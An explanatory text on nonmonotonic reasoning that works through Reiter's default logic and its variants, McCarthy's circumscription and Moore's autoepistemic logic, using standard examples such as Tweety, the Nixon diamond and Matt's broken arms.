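Suppose we guess E = Th({bird(tweety), flies(tweety)}). E₀ contains only bird(tweety), which is the default's prerequisite. Since ¬flies(tweety) is not in E, the default applies, and E₁ contains flies(tweety). E₂ adds whatever follows from the two sentences together, and later stages add nothing. The union of all the stages is the set we guessed, so E is an extension.

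This is the only extension. If another guess contains ¬flies(tweety), the default doesn't apply and we derive only Th({bird(tweety)}), which lacks ¬flies(tweety), so the guess was wrong. If it doesn't, the default applies and we derive the extension we already have, so that guess was wrong too.

If we add to W that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, every extension must contain ¬flies(tweety), because every extension contains W and its consequences. The default then can't apply, and the only extension is Th(W), in which Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly. We don't have to change the default or list penguins as an exception.

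For the Nixon diamond we have

> W = {quaker(nixon), republican(nixon)}
>
> D = {quaker(nixon) : pacifist(nixon) / pacifist(nixon), republican(nixon) : ¬pacifist(nixon) / ¬pacifist(nixon)}

If our guess contains pacifist(nixon) but not its negation, only the Quaker default applies, and we derive Th(W ∪ {pacifist(nixon)}), which is an extension. By the same reasoning, so is Th(W ∪ {¬pacifist(nixon)}). If the guess contains neither sentence, both defaults apply and we derive a contradiction, which is more than we guessed. If it contains both, neither default applies and we derive only Th(W), which is less than we guessed. So there are exactly two extensions.

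The skeptical conclusions are just Th(W), which is not an extension. A skeptical reasoner therefore has no opinion about Nixon's pacifism and holds neither of the belief sets that the theory supports.

Finally, suppose that W is empty and D contains only

> true : ¬p / p

This is the default version of the rule p ← not p. The rule has no stable model and the theory has no extension, because in both cases we derive p only if our guess lacks it.

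If we add this default to the theory about Tweety, it has no extension either. A credulous reasoner then concludes nothing, not even that Tweety is a bird. A skeptical reasoner who applies her definition literally accepts every sentence, because there is no extension that lacks it.

Antoniou describes two attitudes to whether this is a fault in the logic. The first is that a person who writes a meaningless default should not expect an answer, just as we don't blame a programming language for an error in a program. The second is that a logic should tolerate some bad information, especially when the defaults come from several sources, because each source may be sensible by itself and it can be hard to tell which one caused the problem. The second attitude seems more realistic for a large collection of defaults, since the people who wrote them may never have seen each other's work.

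### Finding extensions without guessing

Antoniou reports a University of Toronto survey in which students ranked default logic, presented through its fixed-point definition, as the second most difficult of several nonmonotonic formalisms, after the full version of circumscription. He recommends building extensions by trial and error instead of guessing them. We apply defaults one at a time and keep two sets. The *In* set contains what we have accepted so far, and the *Out* set contains the negations of all the justifications we have relied on. If a sentence appears in both sets, we have contradicted one of our assumptions, so we go back and try another order. If we run out of applicable defaults and the sets still have no sentence in common, the In set is an extension. This method can find every extension.

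TU Dresden's slides contain a good example for practising this. A bank has two defaults and no facts about the applicant:

> true : creditworthy / approveCredit
>
> true : ¬creditworthy / ¬creditworthy

If we start with the first default, In contains approveCredit and Out contains ¬creditworthy. The second default is still applicable, since nothing in In implies that the applicant is creditworthy. Applying it adds ¬creditworthy to In, but that formula is already in Out, so this attempt fails. If we start with the second default, In contains ¬creditworthy, the first default can no longer apply, and the process ends. The only extension is therefore Th({¬creditworthy}), in which the bank has no grounds for approving the loan.

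### What Reiter proved about normal defaults

A default is *normal* if its only justification is its conclusion, and so has the form α : γ / γ. The defaults about Tweety and Nixon are normal, but the bank's first default and the self-defeating one are not. Reiter developed a proof method for normal defaults, which he described as a very large class of commonly occurring defaults.

His first result is that a theory in which every default is normal has at least one extension. We can see why from the In and Out sets. Suppose W is consistent. We apply α : γ / γ only if γ is consistent with In, so In is still consistent after we add γ. The same step puts ¬γ into Out, but a consistent set that contains γ will never contain ¬γ. So no attempt can fail, and we reach an extension by continuing until no applicable default is left. (If there are infinitely many defaults, we have to make sure that we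 don't put any of them off forever.)

This also makes normal defaults a safer way to state the closed-world assumption. For each ground atom A, we include the default true : ¬A / ¬A. Reiter's original definition led to a contradiction for "p or q", but these defaults give two extensions. If we assume ¬p first, we can derive q, which prevents us from assuming ¬q, and the same happens in reverse if we start with ¬q.

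Reiter's second result is *semi-monotonicity*. If we add normal defaults to a normal theory, every extension of the old theory is contained in some extension of the new one. We can repeat the steps that led to the old extension, which can't fail, and then continue with the new defaults. This makes searching for a proof much easier, because if a few defaults are enough to reach a conclusion, and their conclusions are consistent with the facts, that conclusion belongs to some extension regardless of what other defaults the theory contains.

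Even with semi-monotonicity, adding a default can remove a skeptical conclusion. If we have only the Quaker default, Nixon is a pacifist in the single extension, so a skeptical reasoner believes he is one. Adding the Republican default keeps that extension but creates another in which he isn't a pacifist, so the skeptical reasoner has to give up her belief. Semi-monotonicity also applies only to new defaults, so a new fact, such as that Tweety is a penguin, can remove conclusions from an extension.

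### Why normal defaults are not enough

Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that most common default rules are normal when we consider them separately but can lead to strange conclusions together. In Antoniou's example, high school dropouts are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and Bill is a high school dropout. If we write both generalizations as normal defaults, we conclude that Bill is an adult and then that he is employed. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second isn't, because what is typical of adults may not be typical of adults who dropped out of high school.

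We can prevent it by changing the second default to

> adult(bill) : employed(bill) ∧ ¬dropout(bill) / employed(bill)

A default like this, whose justification implies its conclusion but may be stronger, is *semi-normal*. We know that Bill is a dropout, so the justification is inconsistent with the facts and the default doesn't apply to him. Moving ¬dropout(bill) into the prerequisite would keep the default normal, but then, as with a classical rule that lists its exceptions, we would have to establish that an adult was not a dropout before concluding that he had a job.

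Another option is to keep the defaults normal and rank them. In a version of default logic that Gerhard Brewka proposed in 1994, the user can state that "penguins don't fly" takes priority over "birds fly", and when both apply we use the first. A ranking can also express legal principles, such as the principle that a later law overrides an earlier one. Ranking doesn't help with Bill, though, because no default conflicts with the one about employment. We want to avoid concluding that he has a job, without concluding that he is unemployed.

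Semi-normal defaults have a cost, which is that we lose both of Reiter's guarantees. Suppose that Ann comes to dinner unless Bob does, Bob comes unless Carl does, and Carl comes unless Ann does:

> true : ann ∧ ¬bob / ann
>
> true : bob ∧ ¬carl / bob
>
> true : carl ∧ ¬ann / carl

If Ann comes, Carl's default can't apply, so he stays away and Bob comes. But then Ann's default can't apply, and we have no other reason to conclude that she comes. If Ann doesn't come, Carl does, so Bob stays away, and Ann's default then applies, which means she comes. TU Dresden's slides use this pattern to show that a semi-normal theory may have no extension. Unlike true : ¬p / p, none of the three defaults looks wrong by itself. Someone adding Carl's to a collection that already contains the other two would notice the problem only by reading all three together. In *On Interacting Defaults* (1981), Reiter and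 Criscuolo conclude that such interactions require a concept of database integrity different from the conventional one.

### The broken arms

Semi-normal defaults can also give a wrong answer when an extension does exist. In an example from Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, people's arms are usable by default, but a broken arm is an exception:

> true : usable(left) ∧ ¬broken(left) / usable(left)
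>
> true : usable(right) ∧ ¬broken(right) / usable(right)

We remember seeing Matt with a broken arm but can't remember which one it was, so W contains only

> broken(left) ∨ broken(right)

Suppose E contains W, usable(left), usable(right) and everything that follows from them. The first default applies if E is consistent with the left arm being usable and not broken. It is, because the right arm could be the broken one. The second default applies for the same reason, since the left arm could be the broken one. Adding both conclusions to W and deriving what follows gives exactly E, so E is an extension. It is the only one, so even a skeptical reasoner concludes that Matt can use both arms, while also believing that one of them is broken.

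Poole calls this "definitely a bug". When we conclude that the left arm is usable, we implicitly assume that it isn't broken. If we added this assumption to our beliefs, we could infer that the right arm is broken. But only the conclusion of a default goes into the extension, so we never combine this assumption with the same one about the right arm, even though they can't both be true.

We can get the right result for the broken arms by adding the fact that broken arms are not usable. Then usable(left) implies that the left arm is not broken, so the right one is, and we can't apply the second default. This gives two extensions with one usable arm in each, as it should. But adding such a fact works only if the exception rules out the conclusion. We couldn't add a fact that dropouts are unemployed, for example, because some have jobs.

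A more general repair is to include the assumption in the conclusion:

> true : usable(left) ∧ ¬broken(left) / usable(left) ∧ ¬broken(left)

If we do the same for the right arm, both defaults are normal, and again there are two extensions with one usable arm in each. The drawback is that we now believe more. With the corresponding default about employment, we would conclude that an adult finished high school if we knew nothing else about him. This is perhaps less of a drawback than it seems, since we already assumed this when we concluded that he had a job.

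### Changing the consistency check

Other logicians changed the definition of an extension and left the defaults as they were. In 1988 Witold Łukaszewicz proposed *justified default logic*, mainly to guarantee that extensions exist. We keep a record of the justifications we have used. We may apply a new default only if adding its conclusion leaves our beliefs consistent with its own justification and with each one on the record, so no step undermines an earlier assumption. The self-defeating default doesn't apply, and the theory about Tweety keeps its extension. Every theory has at least one extension under this definition, and semi-monotonicity holds for all defaults.

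It doesn't help with the broken arms. After applying the first default, we have recorded the assumption that the left arm is usable and not broken. Adding that the right arm is usable is consistent with this assumption, and also with the assumption that the right arm is not broken. Because we check our beliefs against each assumption separately, we don't detect that the two assumptions together contradict W, and we still conclude that both arms are usable.

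Łukaszewicz's guarantee also has drawbacks. In the bank example, if we first apply the default that approves the loan, we assume that the applicant is creditworthy, so we can no longer apply the default that contradicts this assumption. This creates a second extension, in which the bank approves the loan. The default meant to prevent the approval now does so in only one of the two extensions. We also lose a way to rule out unwanted solutions. In the airport program, a self-defeating rule eliminated any assignment that sent both flights to the same gate. Under Łukaszewicz's definition, the corresponding default never applies, so it doesn't eliminate those assignments.

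*Constrained default logic*, which Torsten Schaub introduced in 1992, requires the assumptions to be consistent with one another. An extension now has two parts, a set E of beliefs and a larger set C that also contains every assumption we made in reaching them. We may apply a default only if its justifications and its conclusion are together consistent with C. If we apply the default about Matt's left arm, C contains the assumption that this arm is not broken. C then implies that the right arm is broken, so we can't apply the default about that arm. Starting with the right arm gives the opposite result, so there are two extensions, and a skeptical reasoner concludes that Matt can use at least one arm. Someone checking the result can also look in C to see what we assumed.

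Extensions always exist in constrained default logic too, but it has the same problem with the loan. It also rules out some sensible reasoning. Antoniou describes a traveller who packs a sweater if the weather may be bad and a swimsuit if it may be good. She doesn't know what the weather will be, so she packs both. In Reiter's logic, and in Łukaszewicz's, both defaults apply. In constrained default logic they can't apply together, because the weather can't be both good and bad. She packs the sweater in one extension and the swimsuit in another, so a skeptical reasoner can't conclude that she should pack either one in particular.

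A default that depends on not knowing something fails completely. For example, a doctor might order a test if she doesn't know whether a patient is allergic to a drug:

> true : allergic, ¬allergic / test

In Reiter's logic, a default with the justifications "allergic" and "not allergic" applies as long as neither is in the extension. In constrained default logic it can never apply, because its two justifications contradict each other.

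*Disjunctive default logic*, which Gelfond, Lifschitz and two colleagues proposed in 1991, solves the problem of Matt's arms with a special "or" that differs in meaning from the classical one. Each extension has to contain either broken(left) or broken(right), so only the default for the other arm applies. This doesn't change the justifications, so the traveller can still pack both things. But whoever writes the theory has to use the special "or".

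For theories that contain only normal defaults, the logics of Reiter, Łukaszewicz and Schaub have the same extensions, so the choice between them matters only when a theory contains other defaults. Antoniou thinks the choice should depend on the application. Delgrande and Schaub show that we can translate both variants into Reiter's logic by adding labelled copies of formulas to track the assumptions. We can't translate Reiter's logic into either variant, which is a reason to keep his definition as the basic one, but this doesn't settle how to read a particular default. The traveller's justifications mean only that the weather *may* be good or bad, but to conclude that Matt's left arm is usable, we have to assume that it isn't broken. In Reiter's notation both kinds of justification come after the colon, so a reader has to work out from the subject matter which kind the author meant.

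## How does circumscription assume that as little as possible is abnormal?

Default logic adds a new kind of rule to classical logic, while McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, adds a premise that a chosen predicate is true of as few things as possible. McCarthy introduced it in 1980 with a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries.

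If we change the puzzle to exclude bridges, the listener who wanted to use one proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. If we tell him the expected solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. We could add that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy calls this cheating, since people solve the puzzle without being told these things.

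We can exclude the bridge and the helicopter by assuming that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the puzzle and common knowledge. But the puzzle doesn't mention oars either, so the same assumption would leave the boat without any. McCarthy avoids this by writing the common knowledge as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it", and then assuming that nothing prevents it unless the facts imply that something does. This requires treating a leak or a lack of oars as an object. He pointed out that ordinary language already allows this, and he challenged his critics to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without such objects.

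By convention, a puzzle has no bridge unless the text mentions one. Someone who met these six people at a real river should treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis, and perhaps look for one upstream. McCarthy (1985), *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, the draft of a paper he published in 1986, describes a similar convention outside puzzles, that a bird can fly unless someone says otherwise. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though he never mentioned that his bird could fly. If the bird was a penguin, he should have said so. The convention would still work if most caged birds were flightless, though it would waste people's time.

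### The formula and its minimal models

Let A(P) be a sentence containing the predicate P, and let A(p) be the same sentence with p in place of P. We write p < P if p is true of some but not all of the things that P is true of, or of none of them when P is true of something:

> p < P means ∀x (p(x) → P(x)) ∧ ¬∀x (P(x) → p(x))

The circumscription of P in A is then

> CIRC[A; P] = A(P) ∧ ¬∃p (A(p) ∧ p < P)

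The second part means that we could not make P true of fewer things and still satisfy A. This is a sentence of *second-order* logic because "∃p" ranges over predicates, not just objects.

If the theory A is "a is a block and b is a block", circumscribing "block" lets us conclude that a and b are the only blocks. If A is "a is a block or b is a block", we conclude that either a is the only block or b is. Reiter's closed-world assumption would make this second theory inconsistent. If A is ∀x (Q(x) → P(x)), circumscribing P lets us conclude that P is true of exactly the things Q is true of, because those are the only things A requires P to be true of.

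Circumscription also covers objects that have no name. Suppose that one block is on another only if the facts require it. With a separate default for each named block, we could conclude for each one that it isn't on block a, but we couldn't conclude that nothing is on block a. McCarthy notes that circumscription also gives us the general conclusion.

We can also describe circumscription by comparing models. Suppose that M and N are models of A with the same objects, and that they agree on everything except P. M is smaller than N if the things P is true of in M are a proper subset of the things it is true of in N. A *minimal model* of A is one for which A has no smaller model. The models of CIRC[A; P] are exactly the minimal models of A, so a conclusion follows from the circumscription if it is true in all of them. The method is nonmonotonic because new facts can eliminate the old minimal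 models and make others minimal.

McCarthy's 1980 version used an infinite list of first-order sentences, one for each p that a formula can describe. He proved that whatever follows from the list is true in all minimal models. The converse can fail, because there may be a smaller set of objects that no formula describes.

### Does Tweety fly?

We now return to the theory with the abnormality predicate:

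> bird(tweety)
>
> ∀x (bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x))

It seems that we only have to minimize ab to conclude that Tweety flies. But the definition above compares only models that agree on everything except ab, so it holds "flies" fixed. We can rewrite the rule as ∀x (bird(x) ∧ ¬flies(x) → ab(x)), which has the form "every Q is P". Minimizing ab therefore gives

> ∀x (ab(x) ↔ bird(x) ∧ ¬flies(x))

This tells us that the abnormal things are the birds that don't fly, but not whether Tweety is one of them.

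To get the conclusion we want, we have to let "flies" change while we minimize ab. In general, we choose some symbols Z that may vary and define

> CIRC[A; P; Z] = A(P, Z) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z (A(p, z) ∧ p < P)

The two models we compare may now differ in Z in any way. They must still have the same objects and agree on every *fixed* symbol, meaning one that is neither minimized nor varied.

If Tweety is the only object, the theory has three models. (The fourth combination, in which she is normal and doesn't fly, violates the rule.)

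| Does she fly? | Is she abnormal? | Minimal with "flies" fixed? | Minimal with "flies" varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |

If "flies" is fixed, we can't compare the first and last models, because they differ on whether Tweety flies. Both are minimal, so neither "Tweety flies" nor "Tweety doesn't fly" is true in every minimal model, and neither follows. If "flies" can vary, the first model is smaller than both others, so it is the only minimal one.

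The positive result holds however many objects there are. Take any model in which something is abnormal. Keep the same objects and the same birds, make nothing abnormal, and let exactly the birds fly. Tweety is still a bird and every normal bird flies, so this is a model too, and a smaller one. The model we started with was therefore not minimal. So nothing is abnormal in any minimal model, and Tweety flies. (Minimal models do exist, because every model in which nothing is abnormal is minimal.)

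Brewka and colleagues give the corresponding proof within the formula, using their example of a professor who normally teaches. For Tweety, we substitute "false" for p and "bird" for z. This shows that the theory can be true with nothing abnormal. It doesn't imply that only birds fly, since bats and aeroplanes also fly in some of the minimal models.

We hold "bird" fixed because, as McCarthy puts it, we decide what is a bird before we decide what flies. His theory starts from the rule that things normally don't fly, so every bird is an abnormal thing. If we let "bird" and the names of the species all vary, and the theory doesn't name any particular bird, then minimizing abnormality leads us to conclude that there are no birds.

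The choice of what to minimize, what to vary and what to hold fixed is part of the *circumscription policy*. The axioms don't include this policy, so someone who reads only the two sentences about Tweety can't tell whether their author would conclude that Tweety flies. McCarthy suggested storing the policy as a separate statement available to the program. He found this somewhat unsatisfactory, partly because the author would have to update the list of varied predicates for each new kind of bird. The policy matters even more when we circumscribe abnormality to assume that facts persist over time. Andrew Baker later obtained different answers in that setting by changing what varies.

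### When one exception has to give way

A single abnormality predicate is usually too crude. If a penguin is abnormal because it doesn't fly, we would also stop assuming that it has feathers. McCarthy therefore made ab apply to numbered "aspects" of a thing. A simpler notation is to use a separate predicate for each rule:

> ∀x (bird(x) ∧ ¬ab₁(x) → flies(x))
>
> ∀x (penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab₂(x) → ¬flies(x))
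>
> ∀x (penguin(x) → bird(x))
>
> penguin(opus)

Opus can't satisfy both rules, so he is either an abnormal bird or an abnormal penguin. If we minimize ab₁ and ab₂ together and let "flies" vary, there are minimal models of both kinds. Circumscription is skeptical, meaning that a conclusion follows only if it is true in all minimal models, so we can't conclude whether Opus flies. Leaving the question open was reasonable for Nixon's pacifism, but here we want the rule about penguins to override the rule about birds.

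*Prioritized circumscription* minimizes some predicates before others. We give ab₂ the higher priority, so that we first look for models with as few abnormal penguins as possible, and consider ab₁ only when two models agree on ab₂. Lifschitz showed that we can write this as a conjunction of ordinary circumscriptions:

> CIRC[A; ab₂ > ab₁; flies] = CIRC[A; ab₂; ab₁, flies] ∧ CIRC[A; ab₁; flies]

To minimize ab₂, we may change both ab₁ and "flies". We can always avoid abnormal penguins by making every penguin an abnormal bird and letting only the other birds fly. So ab₂ is true of nothing, and Opus doesn't fly. Next we minimize ab₁, holding ab₂ fixed. Every penguin has to be an abnormal bird, since none of them fly, but no other bird has to be. Therefore a bird flies if and only if it isn't a penguin.

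We could also get this result without priorities by adding the axiom ∀x (penguin(x) → ab₁(x)), which cancels the rule about birds for penguins. McCarthy used many axioms like this and hoped they would be enough, but then he found a counterexample. Suppose that things normally don't fly, that birds are an exception and normally do, that canaries normally fly, and that Tweety is a canary. If every predicate may vary, Tweety is either an abnormal thing that flies or an abnormal canary that doesn't, because no axiom cancels the rule about things for canaries. Giving the canary rule priority solves this, but McCarthy had no general method for choosing priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Specificity Principle, under which the rule about the narrower class takes priority. This gives the right order in both examples, although whoever writes the axioms still has to put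 that order into the circumscription policy.

### Getting answers out of the formula

Once we have written down the circumscription, the rest is classical reasoning. McCarthy considered this an advantage over default logic, where we have to check outside the logic that an assumption is consistent. But second-order logic has no complete proof procedure, so no program can confirm every consequence of a circumscription, even with unlimited time.

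One practical method is to guess what to substitute for p and z and then check the guess. McCarthy did this with a proof-checking program called EKL. He supplied the two substitutions himself and proved in 21 steps that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. Doing the proof in EKL also exposed mistakes in his axioms. At the time, he knew of no problem-solving program that used circumscription.

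In many cases the formula is equivalent to a first-order one, and we can use an ordinary theorem prover. One such case is when nothing varies and P occurs in A only *positively*, which means inside an even number of negations once we have written A with just "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. Making P true of more things then never makes A false. So if we could remove several objects from P, we could also remove just one of them, because putting the others back would do no harm. We therefore only have to check that no single object is removable:

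> A(P) ∧ ¬∃x (P(x) ∧ A(P without x))

This contains no quantifier over predicates. We can also add to A any conditions in which P occurs only negatively. The check doesn't need to include them, because removing objects from P never makes them false.

McCarthy mentions two other cases in which the formula is first-order. Lifschitz proved in 1984 that it is for a certain class of theories without functions in which every quantifier is "for all". It also is if the language has no functions and all its predicates have one argument, like "bird" and "flies". The formula isn't first-order for the theory that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of a natural number is one too. Circumscribing "natural number" in this theory gives the principle of mathematical induction, which no single first-order sentence can replace.

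If the theory contains only propositional letters, a program can always decide whether a conclusion follows. Even then, the problem is harder than classical propositional reasoning, assuming a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is true. Brewka and colleagues list several specialized provers for restricted kinds of theory.

### Conclusions it cannot give us

A consistent theory may have no minimal model. Suppose that a machine breaks down on some day and stays broken, and that ab is true of the days on which it is broken:

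> ∃x (ab(x) ∧ ∀y (ab(y) → next(y) ≠ x))
>
> ∀x (ab(x) → ab(next(x)))
>
> ∀x ∀y (next(x) = next(y) → x = y)

Every model has a broken day that doesn't follow another broken day. If we make that day normal, the machine is still broken on all the later days, so the breakdown just starts a day later. All three axioms still hold, with fewer broken days. We can repeat this forever, so no model is minimal. The circumscription is therefore inconsistent and implies every statement.

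This can't happen if A contains only "for all" quantifiers, all at the front, and no function symbols vary. If we replace the first axiom with ab(monday), for example, the minimal models are those in which the machine is broken on Monday and every later day, and on no other days.

Circumscription doesn't usually determine whether two names refer to the same thing. Suppose we know that Tweety is a bird, that Opus is a penguin, and that penguins are birds that don't fly. We minimize ab in the rule that normal birds fly, and let "flies" and "penguin" vary. We still can't conclude that Tweety flies, because "Tweety" and "Opus" might be two names for one penguin. If they are, a model can have that penguin as its only abnormal bird, and no model with the same objects and the same assignment of names has fewer.

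When we compare two models, each name refers to the same object in both. Take any model in which two names refer to one object. If there is a minimal model below it, the names refer to one object there too, so we can't conclude that they refer to different ones. By the same argument, we can't newly conclude that they refer to the same one. David Etherington, Robert Mercer and Reiter made this point about circumscription in 1985. We therefore have to supply tweety ≠ opus ourselves.

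Circumscribing equality itself doesn't help. McCarthy's solution, which he admitted was awkward, was to treat the names as the objects. "Tweety" and "Opus" are then different objects because they are different words, and we can minimize a relation e(x, y) that means "x and y name the same thing." If we know that two spellings in a customer list belong to one person, we would conclude that all the other entries belong to different people. But we would have to rewrite every statement about customers as a statement about their names.

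The railway crossing poses a different kind of problem. We want to say that it is unsafe to cross if a train *may* be coming. McCarthy noticed that we shouldn't assume a train is coming, because someone who wanted to catch it would think she was too late and give up. He suggested minimizing "safe" instead, but doubted this would be completely satisfactory. Suppose the theory states that it is safe to cross if no train is coming. If "train" may vary, we minimize "safe" by concluding that a train is coming, which we wanted to avoid. If "train" is fixed, we conclude only that it is safe to cross if and only if no train is coming. Neither policy lets us infer that crossing is unsafe because we don't know whether a train is coming.

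### No penguins anywhere

From the first theory about Tweety, we concluded that nothing was abnormal, which went well beyond what we wanted to know. Suppose we add that penguins are birds that don't fly, without naming any penguin. If we hold "penguin" fixed, the abnormal things are exactly the penguins, and we can conclude only that Tweety flies if she isn't a penguin. This is no better than the classical rule with its list of exceptions. If we let "penguin" vary, we conclude that Tweety flies, but only because we also conclude that there are no penguins. McCarthy noticed the same problem with ostriches and listed it among the "unwanted conclusions" of his method.

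It is tempting to add the obvious fact that penguins exist:

> ∃x penguin(x)

Now every minimal model has exactly one penguin, but it can be any bird, including Tweety. In a model where Tweety is the penguin, we can't make her normal without making another bird abnormal or having no penguins. Adding only the fact that penguins exist therefore makes the default useless, because we can no longer conclude that Tweety or any other particular bird flies.

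Etherington, Sarit Kraus and Donald Perlis objected that minimizing abnormality everywhere amounts to asserting that no unknown exception exists anywhere. A person who assumes that Tweety flies is assuming much less than this, since she knows there are flightless birds she has never heard of. The three proposed limiting the assumption to the things the reasoner is concerned with. McCarthy had briefly suggested something similar, that only the ostriches present in the situation should be allowed to vary.

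We can write a version of this with McCarthy's 1985 definition, which lets us minimize a whole formula and not just a predicate. Let "here" be a fixed predicate for the things within the scope. We state that Tweety is here and that there are penguins elsewhere:

> here(tweety)
>
> ∃x (penguin(x) ∧ ¬here(x))

We then minimize ab(x) ∧ here(x), and let ab, "flies" and "penguin" vary. In any model, we can keep the penguins elsewhere, make every bird here an ordinary one that flies, and still satisfy the theory. So nothing here is abnormal in a minimal model, and Tweety flies. There are still penguins, and we have assumed nothing about how many.

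The author now also has to choose the scope. If she is writing about a zoo and takes "here" to include all its birds, she will conclude that the zoo has no penguins.

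## How can an agent reason from what it does not believe?

Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, uses his own belief that he has no older brother as an example. His parents never told him this, and he never worked it out from other evidence. He believes it because he would know about an older brother if he had one, and he knows of none. Moore calls this *autoepistemic* reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own knowledge or beliefs.

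Moore contrasts this argument with another that reaches the same conclusion. Suppose that most MIT graduates are eldest sons. Moore is an MIT graduate, so he is probably an eldest son. If he turns out to have an older brother, both premises of this second argument may still be true, and he is one of the exceptions. But the first argument's premise that he would know if he had an older brother must have been false, since he had one without knowing it.

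The autoepistemic argument is therefore valid in the ordinary sense, because true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Moore calls only the MIT argument defeasible, although the word usually covers both, since new information can make him withdraw either conclusion. A valid argument can be nonmonotonic if one of its premises is about the reasoner's own beliefs. For example, "I know of no older brother" stops being true when he learns of one. Moore compares it to "I am hungry", whose truth depends on who says it.

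### The consistency operator

McDermott and Doyle's nonmonotonic logic of 1980 adds an operator M to classical logic, where Mp means "p is consistent with what we accept". Their rule about birds is

> ∀x (bird(x) ∧ M flies(x) → flies(x))

and a general rule of inference lets us derive Mp whenever we can't derive ¬p. Reiter's defaults are rules outside the logical language, but this is a sentence within it. A program could therefore reason about the principle, or even derive it from other premises, which Moore considered an advantage.

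McDermott glossed the sentence as "most birds can fly". Moore objected that it makes the much stronger claim that the only birds that can't fly are the ones we can infer can't fly. A single flightless bird that we haven't heard of would make this false. The sentence is a claim about how much we know, like Moore's claim that he would know if he had an older brother.

McDermott and Doyle also pointed out a weakness in their first logic. It allows a theory to contain both Mp and ¬p without contradiction, so we could accept that Tweety doesn't fly while holding that her flying is consistent with everything we accept. The rule of inference specifies when to add Mp, but no rule lets us deny Mp once we have derived ¬p. In 1982 McDermott tried to strengthen the logic by adding the axioms of standard modal logics, which deal with notions such as necessity and possibility. But adding the axioms of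 S5, the modal logic that seemed to fit best, made the logic monotonic.

### Stable expansions

Moore started again with belief as the basic notion. We will write Bp for "I believe p" (Moore writes Lp, and later authors often write Kp). "p is consistent" then becomes ¬B¬p. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proposed three conditions on the set E of everything that an ideally rational agent believes:

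1. E contains everything that follows from it in classical logic.
2. If p is in E, then Bp is in E.
3. If p is not in E, then ¬Bp is in E.

These remove the weakness in McDermott and Doyle's logic. If ¬p is in E, so is B¬p, and E can't also contain ¬B¬p without contradiction. They also explain why it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining" (an old puzzle from a different Moore, the philosopher G. E. Moore). The sentence may be true of someone who hasn't looked outside, but no consistent E contains it. An agent who believed the sentence would believe that it is raining, and would then believe that she believes it is raining, which contradicts the sentence's second half.

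No actual person satisfies these conditions, since they require unlimited time and memory. They also place almost no restriction on what the agent believes about the world. Someone with no evidence at all could believe that the moon is made of cheese and satisfy all three. Moore therefore needed to connect the beliefs to a set A of premises. A *stable expansion* of A is a set E such that

> E = Th(A ∪ {Bp : p ∈ E} ∪ {¬Bp : p ∉ E})

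where Th again means "everything that follows classically", and we treat each Bp as if it were an atomic sentence. Every belief has to follow from the premises together with correct statements of what the agent does and doesn't believe.

As with Reiter's extensions, we have to guess E and then test the guess. E is infinite, but Brewka and colleagues describe a method that requires only a few guesses. For each Bq that occurs in the premises, we add either Bq or ¬Bq. The guess passes if the premises and our additions together imply every q for which we added Bq, and no q for which we added ¬Bq. Each guess that passes gives one stable expansion.

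Moore's argument about his brother has a single premise:

> brother → B brother

If we guess ¬B brother, we can derive ¬brother and can't derive brother, so the guess passes. If we guess B brother, the premise is true automatically and doesn't help us derive brother, so the guess fails. The only stable expansion therefore contains the belief that he has no older brother.

Now suppose he finds a birth certificate, and we add "brother" to the premises. He must believe his premises, so only the guess B brother passes, and the old conclusion disappears. We can keep the original premise, because he does have an older brother and now believes it. The premise was false before he found the certificate, when he had a brother but didn't believe it. But B always refers to his current beliefs, so nothing in the new theory shows that he used to be wrong about how much he knew.

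Moore's second example has two premises, ¬Bp → q and ¬Bq → p. There are four guesses:

| Guess | What we can derive | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| ¬Bp and ¬Bq | both p and q | no |
| ¬Bp and Bq | q but not p | yes |
| Bp and ¬Bq | p but not q | yes |
| Bp and Bq | neither p nor q | no |

The agent has grounds for believing p only if it doesn't believe q, and grounds for believing q only if it doesn't believe p, so there are two stable expansions. A theory may also have no stable expansion, as when its only premise is ¬Bp → p, the counterpart of the rule p ← not p.

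### A belief that supports itself

The premise Bp → p, "if I believe p, then p is true", has two stable expansions. If we guess ¬Bp, we can't derive p, so the guess is consistent with the result. If we guess Bp, we can derive p, so this guess is consistent too. In the second expansion, the agent's only reason for believing p is that it believes p.

Moore's definition permits this because he wanted it to guarantee that the agent's beliefs are true if the agent's premises are, and the second expansion meets this standard. If p holds whenever the agent believes it, and the agent believes it, then p holds. The agent has therefore made no mistake, although he had no reason to start believing p.

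Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011), in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, think that self-supporting beliefs are sometimes reasonable. For example, a patient's belief that he is getting better makes him optimistic, and his optimism helps him to get better. But believing that Tweety can fly does not affect whether she can, and the three agree that self-supporting beliefs have no place in default reasoning.

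Skeptical inference doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a secretary trusts her own records, so she accepts that if she believes the weekly meeting has moved, then it has. She also accepts that if she doesn't believe it has moved, it is at noon as usual:

> B moved → moved
>
> ¬B moved → noon

She has heard nothing about a change, so she ought to conclude that the meeting is at noon. But in a second expansion, she believes the meeting has moved because she believes it has, and this expansion doesn't contain "noon". If she reasons skeptically, she therefore can't say when the meeting is.

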